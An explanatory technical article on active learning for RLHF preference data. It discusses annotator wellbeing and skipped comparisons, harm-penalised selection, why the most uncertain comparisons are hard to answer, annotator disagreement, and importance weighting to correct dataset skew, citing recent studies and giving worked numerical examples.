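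In December 2024, reports emerged that Google had narrowed the grounds on which contractors rating its Gemini models' responses could skip a prompt. Under the old guidelines, the contractors, who worked for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed TechCrunch's report on the internal guidance. Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

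Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) found this explanation largely plausible but doubted it would reassure everyone. A lawyer can judge the layout of a physics answer, but a single verdict on which of two answers is better combines judgments of layout and physics.

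The change was about expertise, not distress, and the exception for harmful content remained. But as reported, that exception covers only content that needs a consent form, so it may not help someone upset by an ordinary-looking prompt.

Skips cause more trouble when a system selects comparisons by uncertainty, because the most uncertain comparisons may also be the hard or unpleasant ones that people most want to skip. A skip adds no label, so the comparison keeps its high score and can go to one person after another until somebody answers. Each person who skips has probably read some of it first, so one disturbing comparison could upset five people and produce only one label.

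When annotators can skip a comparison, the person who finally answers it may not be typical. Suppose 100 annotators see two replies to a request for a cruel joke. Sixty prefer the reply that tells the joke and 40 prefer the one that declines. If 30 of those 40 skip because the joke upsets them, and only 6 of the other 60 skip, the recorded verdicts are 54 to 10. Recorded support for the joke is then 84%, although only 60% of the annotators prefer it. Developers could limit how often a skipped comparison is shown again, and record skips so that they can at least see where answers are missing.

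### Changing what the rule selects

A developer could also stop the selection rule from sending so much harmful material in the first place. Nobody appears to have tested whether this improves the wellbeing of preference annotators. The simplest version subtracts a penalty from each comparison's uncertainty:

Score = U − λH

U is the uncertainty score, such as the mutual information in bits, and H is the predicted chance that the comparison contains harmful text. The weight λ is the amount of information the developer would give up to spare an annotator one harmful comparison. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) provides a precedent by covering active learning methods where the cost of a label can depend on both the item and the annotator, and harm could be treated as another cost.

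Take four invented comparisons and a budget of two labels.

| Comparison | U | H | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two soup recipes | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Two explanations of a tax rule | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.14 |
| Two openings for a violent story | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Two replies to a message about self-harm | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

Without a penalty, the rule picks self-harm and the violent story. If the comparisons are unrelated, so that their information adds up, these two provide 0.56 bits and 0.9 expected harmful items. At λ = 0.5, the rule picks tax and the story, for 0.41 bits and 0.31 expected harmful items. At λ = 1, it picks tax and soup, which removes almost all the expected harm but also 64% of the information. The reward model then learns a little more about soup and nothing about how to answer someone who is thinking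 about self-harm, where a mistake could be far more serious.

A cap could keep some of those difficult comparisons. If at most one of the two items could have a predicted harm above 0.2, the rule would choose the self-harm and tax items, which would provide 0.45 bits of information and an expected 0.61 harmful items. Unlike a penalty, a cap can also limit how much harmful material each person sees in a shift. A cap can still weaken training, and DeepMind's researchers suspected that their limits on collecting data for Sparrow had this effect.

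Penalties and caps both depend on H, which is probably least reliable on the comparisons that leave the reward model uncertain. These comparisons are often unfamiliar or disputed, and a harm classifier learns from labelled examples and does best on familiar text. The classifier may also have the same gaps as the reward model, especially if both started from the same language model.

The penalty makes these errors worse. Among uncertain comparisons, it ranks those with a low H higher, including harmful ones that the classifier has missed. If someone describes self-harm in slang and the classifier puts H at 0.1 instead of 0.6, the score at λ = 1 becomes 0.20, the highest in the table. If the classifier instead flags a harmless question about medication, the question drops out of the queue, so nobody labels it or discovers the mistake.

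Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) give some figures on this kind of error in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 to classify 50,000 comments that Google's raters had already judged. The model agreed with the raters on about 98% of decisions about election misinformation, but on only 90–91% of those about hate speech, harassment and violent extremism. It missed one comment that was probably a disguised slur. The raters probably made some of the errors themselves. When the researchers reviewed a sample of disagreements about hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the rater in 43%. Today's models are much stronger than PaLM 2, but disguised and disputed cases are probably still harder than the rest.

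### Replacing or choosing the annotator

An AI judge can spare people from seeing some of the worst material. Thomas and colleagues simulated letting one act alone on clear violations. If 95% of the comments it flagged had to be real violations, it could handle 61% of the hate speech, 83% of the violent extremism and 49% of the harassment. At 99%, it could handle 42% of the extremism, but it couldn't reach that standard for hate speech or harassment.

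In a pilot on a live queue of user reports, Thomas and colleagues tested a different use of the model, removing harmless items. Raters normally find about 90% of the reports there to be mistaken. Based on a sample of 2,700, they estimate that the model could remove 41.5% of the queue while still passing on 95% of the violations. This saves labour but doesn't protect the remaining raters, because on these figures the share of violations in what they read would rise from about 10% to 16%. If the employer filled the time saved with more reports, each shift would contain about 60% more harmful content. Thomas and colleagues suggest that automating the worst cases may improve raters' wellbeing, but they didn't measure it.

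In preference collection, an AI judge could answer every comparison above some level of predicted harm and leave the rest to people. But even a judge that applies a written policy accurately may disagree with people about which of two replies to a suicidal person is kinder. The reward model would then learn the judge's opinion on some of the questions where human judgement matters most. Trained volunteers could check a small random sample of the judge's verdicts, which would still expose people to some harmful material, but much less.

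Sending every harmful comparison to trained volunteers would move exposure without reducing it. If 100 annotators each see one such comparison a day, routing all 100 comparisons to five volunteers gives each volunteer 20. Training and shorter shifts might make up for this, but that is untested. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a recommender system that assigns labeling tasks based partly on annotators' mood and fatigue, to get better labels. A similar system could give an upset annotator comparisons about harmless topics, such as recipes, for the rest of the day. But it would need honest reports of how people felt, and contractors might not admit to distress if they thought they would lose work.

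## Why are the most uncertain comparisons often the hardest to answer?

In 1992, Lang and Baum reported that their attempt to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits had failed because people couldn't answer the learning algorithm's questions. The algorithm invented images and asked people which digit each one showed. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) recounts that a typical image was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent.

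To separate 5s from 7s, an algorithm has to find the boundary between them. In theory, images that blur the two digits together provide the most information about where that boundary lies, because they fall near it. But people are typically inconsistent about exactly where one concept ends and another begins, so their answers about these images were the least reliable.

Choosing from a pool of real images would have avoided most of the blurs, because people rarely write a digit that looks like two different digits. A pool helps less with preferences, because two responses from the same language model are often almost equally good. A pool of ordinary text can therefore contain thousands of comparisons that are as hard to judge as the blurs.

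### Reward differences and annotator error

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, 88% of answers favour it. If the difference is 0.2, only 55% do. Distinguishing 55% from an even split requires a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which takes roughly 385 answers at the usual 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²). For a difference of 2, the same formula gives 7 answers. Even with 385 answers, a test would detect the 0.2 difference only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 780 answers.

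Near-ties still have some value. A reward model learns from many comparisons together, so it doesn't need 385 answers about each pair. Under Bradley–Terry, one answer about the near-tie gives more than twice as much information about the size of the reward difference as one answer about the clear pair. If two responses are almost equally good, preferring the wrong one also does little damage.

But this argument assumes that people's answers follow the formula, and small biases matter most when the responses are close. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that longer answers look more helpful and that annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer. Suppose the worse response is longer, and its length adds 0.3 to its apparent reward. In the clear pair, support for the better response falls from 88% to 85%. In the near-tie, it falls from 55% to 47.5%, so the majority prefers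 the worse response, and collecting more answers only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### How ties get past an ensemble

In theory, an ensemble should avoid pure ties, because variance and mutual information are both zero when every model predicts an even chance. But a crude measure of disagreement can still select ties. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses a measure that counts votes. If a share p of the models favour response A, the score is p(1 − p), however confident each model is.

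| | Near-tie | Strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the annotator prefers A | 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Vote score | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mutual information | 0.0003 bits | 0.51 bits |

Both pairs get the highest vote score possible with five models, although an answer about the near-tie would give the models almost no information. This flaw doesn't always matter. In tests on simulated control tasks, Shin and colleagues got better results from ensemble disagreement than from the other methods they tried, including information gain.

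Even the better measures can fail when uncertainty estimates are poor. Five reward models trained on few labels from different random starts may predict preference probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for a pair that is really a tie. Their mutual information is then 0.06 bits instead of zero. A rule that selects the highest-scoring pairs from thousands of candidates will tend to pick pairs whose scores are inflated by chance.

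### Questions that models could not learn

Uncertainty rules can also fill a dataset with questions the model can't learn from. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods, including BALD, on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes worse.

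To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and tracked how much probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, that probability stayed low throughout. They looked at 100 of these questions from two of the datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. Some required the model to read text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car. Others needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, and some were too vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Early on, the active learning methods picked many questions the model couldn't learn, and they moved on to easier ones only as those ran low.

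When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly questions of this kind, active learning reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 2 to 3. Removing a quarter helped less, and a tenth less still. This diagnosed the problem but was not a practical remedy, because they needed the answer to every question in the pool to decide which ones to remove.

The answers came from existing datasets, so the experiment measured what was hard for models, which may be easy for people. Almost anyone can read a word on a car, for example, but a vague question about a full shelf has no single right answer for people or models.

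Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, found a similar problem with text. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each active learning method chose 3,500 items to add to a starting set of 500, from a pool of 60,000 drawn equally from three datasets. None of the methods consistently beat random selection.

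The uncertainty-based methods improved after the researchers removed the hardest quarter of the pool. On a fourth dataset that wasn't in the pool, accuracy with an entropy rule rose from 75.6% to 77.8%, while random selection stayed at about 74%. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and results varied by a percentage point or two between runs, so some of the improvement may be chance.

The hardest items were hard for different reasons. One described a skier on the edge of a metal ramp and asked whether it followed that the skier was on the edge of the ramp. The recorded answer was no, which looks like a labelling mistake. Another gave a baseball player's birth date as March 1989 and claimed he was in his forties, so the model needed arithmetic to reject that claim.

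Some hard items were also useful. On the hardest test set, models trained on medium and hard items scored 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for models trained on easy and medium ones. A developer who removes every hard item may therefore lose some of the most useful ones. But models trained only on hard and nearly unlearnable items scored 34% on the easiest test set, about the same as guessing.

### Difficult pairs in preference training

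Similar experiments with preference data have produced conflicting results. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that difficult pairs harm DPO. They measured difficulty by training a model on half the data and checking how badly it predicted the verdicts in the other half. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned pairs in much the same order, even with different training data and random seeds, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the pairs themselves.

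When Gao and colleagues dropped the harder half of UltraFeedback, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method tends to favour longer responses, which may account for some of the gain, but both models also improved on a version of the test that adjusts for length.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in another dataset, and performance didn't recover, so most of those labels were probably not mistakes. The pairs could still have been ties, because reversing a random label produces another random label. Varying the model's size gave stronger evidence. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with the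 easiest 81%. If the excluded pairs were all ties, we wouldn't expect a larger model to benefit much from including more of them.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. For each pair, they used an already aligned model to calculate the winning response's reward minus the losing response's, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest differences. This worked better than a random 10% on all four datasets, for DPO and for training reward models. With DPO, the advantage in length-adjusted win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. The selected 10% also beat the full dataset on that measure for three of the four datasets, but reward models trained on the full data usually scored higher overall.

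Many of the pairs that Qi and colleagues describe as boundary cases may not be near-ties. They ranked negative differences below zero, so their selection starts with pairs where the aligned model strongly favoured the response that lost. If the model disagreed with at least a tenth of the recorded verdicts, the selected 10% would all be pairs where it favoured the losing response. Gao and colleagues used a loss that also ranks such pairs as the most difficult, so their method discards roughly the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep.

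Gao and colleagues removed pairs from a full dataset, while Qi and colleagues chose which tenth to keep, so the two experiments aren't direct opposites. Gao and colleagues also measured difficulty with versions of the model they were training, and Qi and colleagues used a separate model, so a pair could be difficult by one measure and not by the other. These differences make it hard to say whether difficult pairs are good or bad for preference training in general.

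Neither result transfers directly to active learning, because both methods sort pairs after the verdicts are known. A selection rule has to choose pairs before anyone judges them, when an upset looks like any other pair with a confident prediction. Three of Qi and colleagues' four datasets also had synthetic verdicts, including UltraFeedback, which Gao and colleagues also used. Developers can avoid near-ties without knowing the verdicts by using the gap-seeking rules of Melikidze and colleagues.

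### Why annotators disagree

People disagree about which response is better much more often than a reward model's training data usually suggests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' answers from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. They strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

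The researchers sorted samples of the contested pairs by cause, and a pair could have several causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Other disagreements were about formatting, technical depth or taste, such as which recipe for refried beans better imitated the poem "Jabberwocky". In MultiPref, people also disagreed about refusals and safety, including whether a model should describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Most disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in what people want rather than from carelessness.

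Yet a reward model isn't necessarily uncertain about the pairs people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small predicted reward differences could identify strongly contested pairs. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on their measure, where 0.5 is chance. Selecting near-ties with these models would find no more contested pairs than random selection, and perhaps slightly fewer.

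Selecting the most uncertain comparisons would find more true ties. One Bradley–Terry model gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning for MultiPref pairs with a clear consensus, and 66% for pairs that most annotators called ties. So the most uncertain comparisons are often hard to answer because the responses are about equally good, but there is less reason to expect them to divide people.

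Some models predict a range of rewards for each response and learn from every annotator's answer instead of only the majority verdict. They were better at finding contested pairs, but their best scores were only 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. A selection rule that requested more labels when the predicted ranges were wide would send annotators more of the comparisons that divide them.

### Ties, missing skills and values

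When a comparison is hard, the developer needs to know why. Asking again can help show whether the options are equally good, the annotator lacks a necessary skill, or annotators have different values.

| Reason it is hard | Example | Likely result of asking again | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tie | "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." | The same person may change their answer | Record a tie and stop asking |
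| Missing skill | A physics explanation with a subtle error | Experts agree, while others guess or make the same mistake | Ask an expert |
| Disagreement of values | Whether to answer the question about disciplining a pet | Each person repeats their answer, but people differ | Record everyone's answer |

The model, rather than the person, may lack the needed skill. In that case, people agree on the answer but the model can't learn the distinction, as with the word on the car. A stronger model may learn from the same label later, so the label is worth keeping even if the current model trains without it.

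Discarding ties does little harm. Angluin and colleagues made this idea precise by allowing people to answer "I don't know" and accepting any classification of those items from the finished model. For example, if nobody can tell whether a blurred digit is a 5 or a 7, the model can label it as either without being wrong.

That reasoning doesn't work for disagreements of values. Suppose 60 of 100 people want a model to answer a question and 40 want it to refuse. They know what they want, and the split is a fact about the people the model will serve. If a developer discards the comparison, the model will still have to answer or refuse when a user asks the question, but its behaviour will depend on other training examples. Keeping only the majority verdict also loses the split, because 60 to 40 then looks the same as 100 to 0.

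Dataset builders do discard pairs with high disagreement. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves them out, which reduces the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000.

An AI judge may not preserve disagreement among people. When people were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge Zhang and colleagues tested chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. They recommend removing contested prompts from benchmarks that use such judges, since a model can lose points for a choice that many people would support. This makes sense for a benchmark, but removing them from training data would also remove the evidence of what people want.

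Liu and colleagues point out that developers first have to decide what a reward model should estimate, such as an average preference, the preferences of a particular group or individual, or a compromise that holds up across groups. Developers can't make that choice later unless they have kept the individual answers.

### Questions people can answer

Choosing easier questions is one way to get more reliable answers. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions when teaching robots what people want. The rule selects the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate reward functions. For two options, a question's score is the average of 1 − P over possible answers and reward functions, where P is the probability of that answer under that reward function. The score is highest when each option has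 a 50% chance of being chosen under every reward function. This happens when the two options are identical, so a question that nobody can answer usefully gets the top score. The rule works in practice only because the search usually settles on some other question.

Even when the options differ, they can be too close to judge. If a robot is learning how fast people want it to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, a robot using volume removal might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

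Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the same quantity that BALD uses, because it favours questions that the person can answer confidently. In simulations of four tasks, information gain learned faster than volume removal and led to fewer wrong answers. But it led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Much of its advantage therefore came from avoiding volume removal's flaws.

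Participants also rated the information-gain questions easier, on average, for simulated driving, simulated throwing and a real robot arm. Fifteen people answered questions about the two simulations and twelve answered questions about the robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each rule in a random order. In the two simulations, participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions. The study didn't compare these questions with random ones. It's also much easier to predict how people will judge a robot's movements than how they will judge two essays. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses the same balance between information and ease in a system that also learns from demonstrations.

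A "no preference" option makes near-ties less troublesome because choosing it is evidence that the difference in reward is small. Under one version of the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, a person chooses it 46% of the time when the rewards are equal or differ by 0.2, but 22% of the time when they differ by 2. In their simulations, adding the option consistently reduced wrong answers.

People might also choose "no preference" because they don't understand the responses or don't want to judge them. A separate "cannot judge" option, like the one Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, would help distinguish these cases from real ties. Without it, a reward model could learn that a correct physics answer and a wrong one are equally good.

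Repeated labels help most with comparisons that are already fairly clear. For a reward difference of 2, a majority vote of three people picks the better response 96% of the time, up from 88% for one person. For a difference of 0.2, it picks the better response 57% of the time, up from 55%, and a vote of five raises this to only 59%. Two extra labels on a near-tie would usually be more useful on other comparisons.

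Repeating a question also works only if people make independent mistakes. Angluin and colleagues distinguish random errors, which repetition can correct, from persistent ones, which recur every time. If annotators share a bias toward long answers, a majority vote will confirm it. Asking the same person twice can still help, because a changed answer suggests a tie and a repeated one suggests a firm preference. Annotators would need a gap between the two questions, or they might remember their first answer.

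### Matching comparisons to annotators

Matching comparisons to people works best when the problem is a missing skill. The reliability model in Liu and colleagues' survey multiplies the difference in quality between two responses by the annotator's reliability. Someone with a reliability of 0.1 judging a difference of 2 therefore picks the better response only 55% of the time, as does someone with a reliability of 1 judging a difference of 0.2. A developer can't tell from these answers alone whether the annotator was unreliable or the question was hard, and needs several people to judge some of the same pairs to find out.

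The same model suggests that the most reliable annotators should judge the closest comparisons, if the estimates are right. For a near-tie with a difference of 0.2, an annotator with a reliability of 2 provides nearly four times as much information about the reward difference as one with a reliability of 1. For a difference of 2, the more reliable annotator provides about a third less, because their answers are so consistent that they reveal little about the size of the difference. This division of work could also give the most reliable annotators the most tiring comparisons. Liu and colleagues cite newer methods that let reliability vary with the type of question, so the most reliable annotator may differ from one comparison to the next.

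A stronger AI model can sometimes supply the missing skill. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends a pair to a stronger language model only when the reward model is unsure, then uses the verdict immediately in training. This could work well for a question about code, but on a question of values the verdict would be just another opinion.

An annotator can also get a low reliability score for holding a minority opinion rather than for doing poor work. If 70% of annotators want a model to answer a certain kind of request and 30% want it to refuse, a scoring system that treats everyone's preferences as the same will give the 30% lower scores. If the system then sends similar comparisons to the annotators with the highest scores, the minority will be asked less often, and the majority's share of the recorded answers will grow even though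 nobody has changed their mind. Developers could reduce this risk by measuring reliability only on questions with answers they can check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

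## How does selection skew the dataset and the model trained on it?

Even if annotators answered every comparison perfectly, a selected dataset would misrepresent how people use the model, because the selection rule picks some kinds of comparison far more often than they occur in practice. Developers may want this, but any average they compute from the selected data will be wrong unless they correct for the selection, and a model trained on the data may generalize incorrectly to ordinary use.

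### From the selected sample back to the pool

Let p(x) be the share of the pool that consists of comparisons of type x, and q(x) their share of the selected comparisons. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the enrichment factor, here extended from harmful items to items of any type. Its inverse is the importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). To estimate the average of some quantity L over the whole pool, such as a reward model's error rate, a developer weights each of the M selected comparisons:

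Estimate = (1/M) × sum of w(xᵢ) × L(xᵢ)

Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary and 5% are odd, and the rule takes half its comparisons from each group.

| | Ordinary prompts | Odd prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 95% | 5% |
| Share of selected comparisons | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward model's error rate | 10% | 40% |

The error rate on the selected data is 25%, halfway between 10% and 40%. The true rate across the pool is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%. Weighting the selected data gives the same rate, since 0.5 × 1.9 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 40% = 11.5%.

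Unweighted scores can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second reward model errs on 12% of ordinary prompts and 20% of odd ones. Its error rate is 16% on the selected data, much better than the first model's 25%, but 12.4% across the pool, slightly worse than the first model's 11.5%.

Accuracy on newly labelled comparisons is also a poor measure of progress. An entropy rule picks comparisons that the reward model predicts are near-ties, so a model with accurate probabilities will get about half of every new batch wrong, however much it has improved on everything else.

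Weights restore the proportions of the pool, which may differ from those of real use. If the pool came from red-teamers or from an older version of the language model, correct weights will give an accurate average for that pool, but not necessarily for real use.

### Missing weights and extreme weights

An item can be weighted only if the rule had some chance of selecting it. Most rules rank the candidates and take the top ones, so the rest have no chance of being selected. Weighting can't correct for those items because the sample contains none of them. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, work out the resulting error, which is the excluded items' contribution to the average. If a rule never selects a group that makes up 60% of the pool, and the model errs on 5% of that group, the corrected estimate of the model's error rate will still be 3 percentage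 points too low.

One remedy is to make selection partly random. The selection rule can draw items with probabilities that rise with their scores, or it can pick at random a fixed fraction of the time and take the top item otherwise. The developer has to record each item's selection probability when it is selected, because the model used to compute that probability will soon change.

The simple weighted average also assumes that each draw is independent. In a pool, an item that already has a label can't come up again, so the probabilities shift with every pick. Farquhar and colleagues derive a weight that allows for this:

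v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the number of items in the pool, M is the total number of labels, m is the item's place in the order of selection, and q is now the probability of picking that particular item at that step. Under random selection q is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. With a pool of 10,000 and a budget of 1,000 labels, the first item selected has a weight of 0.19 if it was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is correct on average for any model chosen independently of the labelled data.

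An estimate can be correct on average and still be far off in any one sample. Suppose a type of comparison makes up 20% of the pool but only 0.1% of selections, so each selected one gets a weight of 200. A sample of 1,000 will contain about one on average, and that one label carries a fifth of the total weight. If the reward model gets it wrong, the estimated error rate rises by 20 percentage points. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing none.

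A small random share has a related drawback. If the rule picks the top item 90% of the time and a random one 10% of the time, with the same pool and budget as before, the roughly 100 random labels carry about 95% of the weight, so the corrected estimate is little more than their average. Selection probabilities that rise smoothly with the score usually spread the weight more evenly.

Weighting can even reduce variance when the selection rule is good. If the rule picked each item with probability proportional to the model's loss on it, every weighted loss would be equal and a single label would give the exact average loss. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the losses in advance, but a rule that tends to find high-loss items provides part of this reduction.

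### When skew changes what a model learns

A reward model that can distinguish ordinary prompts from odd ones can learn what people want on each, whatever the mix, even if the dataset's average is wrong. The mix matters when the model can't fit both kinds of prompt well and has to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other.

Suppose 95% of the prompts in a pool are ordinary and 5% are odd, and people prefer the longer of two answers 30% of the time on ordinary prompts and 90% of the time on odd ones. A crude reward model gives the same reward for length on every prompt. Across the pool, the longer answer wins 33% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model would learn a reward of −0.71 for being longer. If selection makes half the sample odd prompts, the longer answer wins 60% of the time and the learned reward is +0.41. The model would then favour long answers on the ordinary prompts, where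 people usually want short ones, even though every label was accurate. Importance weights would bring the 60% back to 33%.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that the effect of weighting depends on how flexible the model is. When they fitted a straight line to data that didn't follow one, the unusual points that the rule favoured pulled the line away from the rest. Weighting brought it close to the line they would have got by labelling the whole pool. But when they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, weighting made it slightly worse. Three variations on the experiment gave similar or slightly worse results.

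Their explanation is that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training data too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new data. Active learning picks hard examples, which raises the training loss. Leaving the skew in place therefore happens to discourage overfitting.

This is a good reason not to apply weights automatically in training, but it's weak evidence about preference data. A digit classifier is much smaller than a modern reward model, and the cancellation depends on how badly the model overfits. Farquhar and colleagues expect weights to help more when there is little overfitting, as may be true of a reward model that sees each comparison only once. They recommend using the weights in evaluation, where the model can no longer overfit.

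### Early mistakes that selection never revisits

More labels won't necessarily fix a skewed sample. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which a learner never corrects its mistake. The data lie along a line in four groups, here called A to D from left to right.

| Group | Share of the data | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Negative |
| B | 5% | Positive |
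| C | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| D | 45% | Positive |

The learner must choose one cut-off and label everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive. The best cut-off is between A and B, where the learner gets only the left half of C wrong, an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels, probably mostly from A and D. With ten labels, there is a 60% chance that none comes from B. The learner then places its cut-off somewhere in the middle, inside C, and queries the point nearest to it. That point is also in C, and so is every later one. The learner never queries B, because B is far from the cut-off and the learner's predictions there have high confidence. The cut-off settles in the middle of C, and the learner wrongly classifies all of B as negative, so its error is 5%, twice the lowest possible.

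A reward model could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose it learns from its first few hundred labels that people prefer detailed answers, but 5% of prompts come from people who want a single word. If it confidently predicts that people will prefer the detailed answer on those prompts too, an entropy rule will skip them. Random selection would include about ten of them in every 200 prompts.

One remedy is to track every plausible model instead of the single best guess. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes an algorithm that does this. When it has labels only from A and D, every cut-off between those groups is still possible. These cut-offs classify B differently, so the algorithm requests a label from B. When all the possible cut-offs give a point the same label, the algorithm assigns that label itself and keeps the point in the training set. Easy items therefore stay in the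 data at their natural frequency without anyone having to label them.

An ensemble of reward models is a rough version of this idea, but it offers no such guarantee. If its members share a flaw, they may all put their cut-off inside C and be confidently wrong about B. Filling in labels would then add the mistake to the training data.

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to sort the pool into clusters before labelling, then sample at random within each. The algorithm makes fewer queries in clusters whose labels turn out to be nearly uniform. This makes a group like B much harder to overlook, provided the clustering separates it from its neighbours. But the method can waste labels on ambiguous clusters. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two equally large clusters, one with 5% minority labels and the other with an even split that no further division can resolve. Their algorithm would make ten times as many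 queries in the second cluster as in the first, and random selection would do better.

### What selection did to preference datasets

Melikidze and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on preferences, because they analysed the datasets that their selection rules produced. Every rule used the same prompts, so the rules skewed only which two responses the judge compared. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5.

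| Selection rule | Average winning response | Average losing response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |

InfoMax, which selects response pairs only for their uncertainty, filled its dataset with mediocre text. Its winning responses were, on average, barely better than the losing responses under random selection. A language model trained on such pairs learns to imitate winners that would often have lost in other datasets, which probably helps explain why InfoMax did so badly with DPO.

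The dataset was skewed because InfoMax favored models whose response quality was erratic. Large recent models scored nearly full marks every time, so the reward model's uncertainty about them fell. Smaller and older models usually failed but occasionally wrote something good, so their quality stayed hard to predict and InfoMax kept choosing them. If the judge had been better at telling strong responses apart, the reward model might have stayed uncertain about those too.

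Average quality doesn't show whether a skewed dataset is bad for training. The response pairs chosen by InfoMax and DeltaUCB both averaged 3.41, well below random selection's 4.04. InfoMax's data was bad for training, but DeltaUCB paired excellent responses with terrible ones, and models trained on its data did far better.

The effect of the skew also depends on the training method. Double Thompson sampling, which had done badly with DPO, performed well with two similar methods, IPO and SimPO, once the dataset was large. So it's hard for a developer to choose the right skew before knowing how the dataset will be used.

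Importance weights can't correct the selection bias in the InfoMax dataset, because the rule gave 434 of the 435 possible pairs for each prompt no chance of selection. The Thompson sampling rules are random, so a developer could in principle estimate each pair's selection probability by running them many times and counting how often the pair is selected.

### When another model inherits the data

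Developers often keep labeled data after replacing the model that selected it. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes Burr Settles's 2009 warning that such a training set may be less useful to a new class of model. The examples the old model was uncertain about may be easy for the new one, and the dataset may contain few examples of the kind the new model handles poorly.

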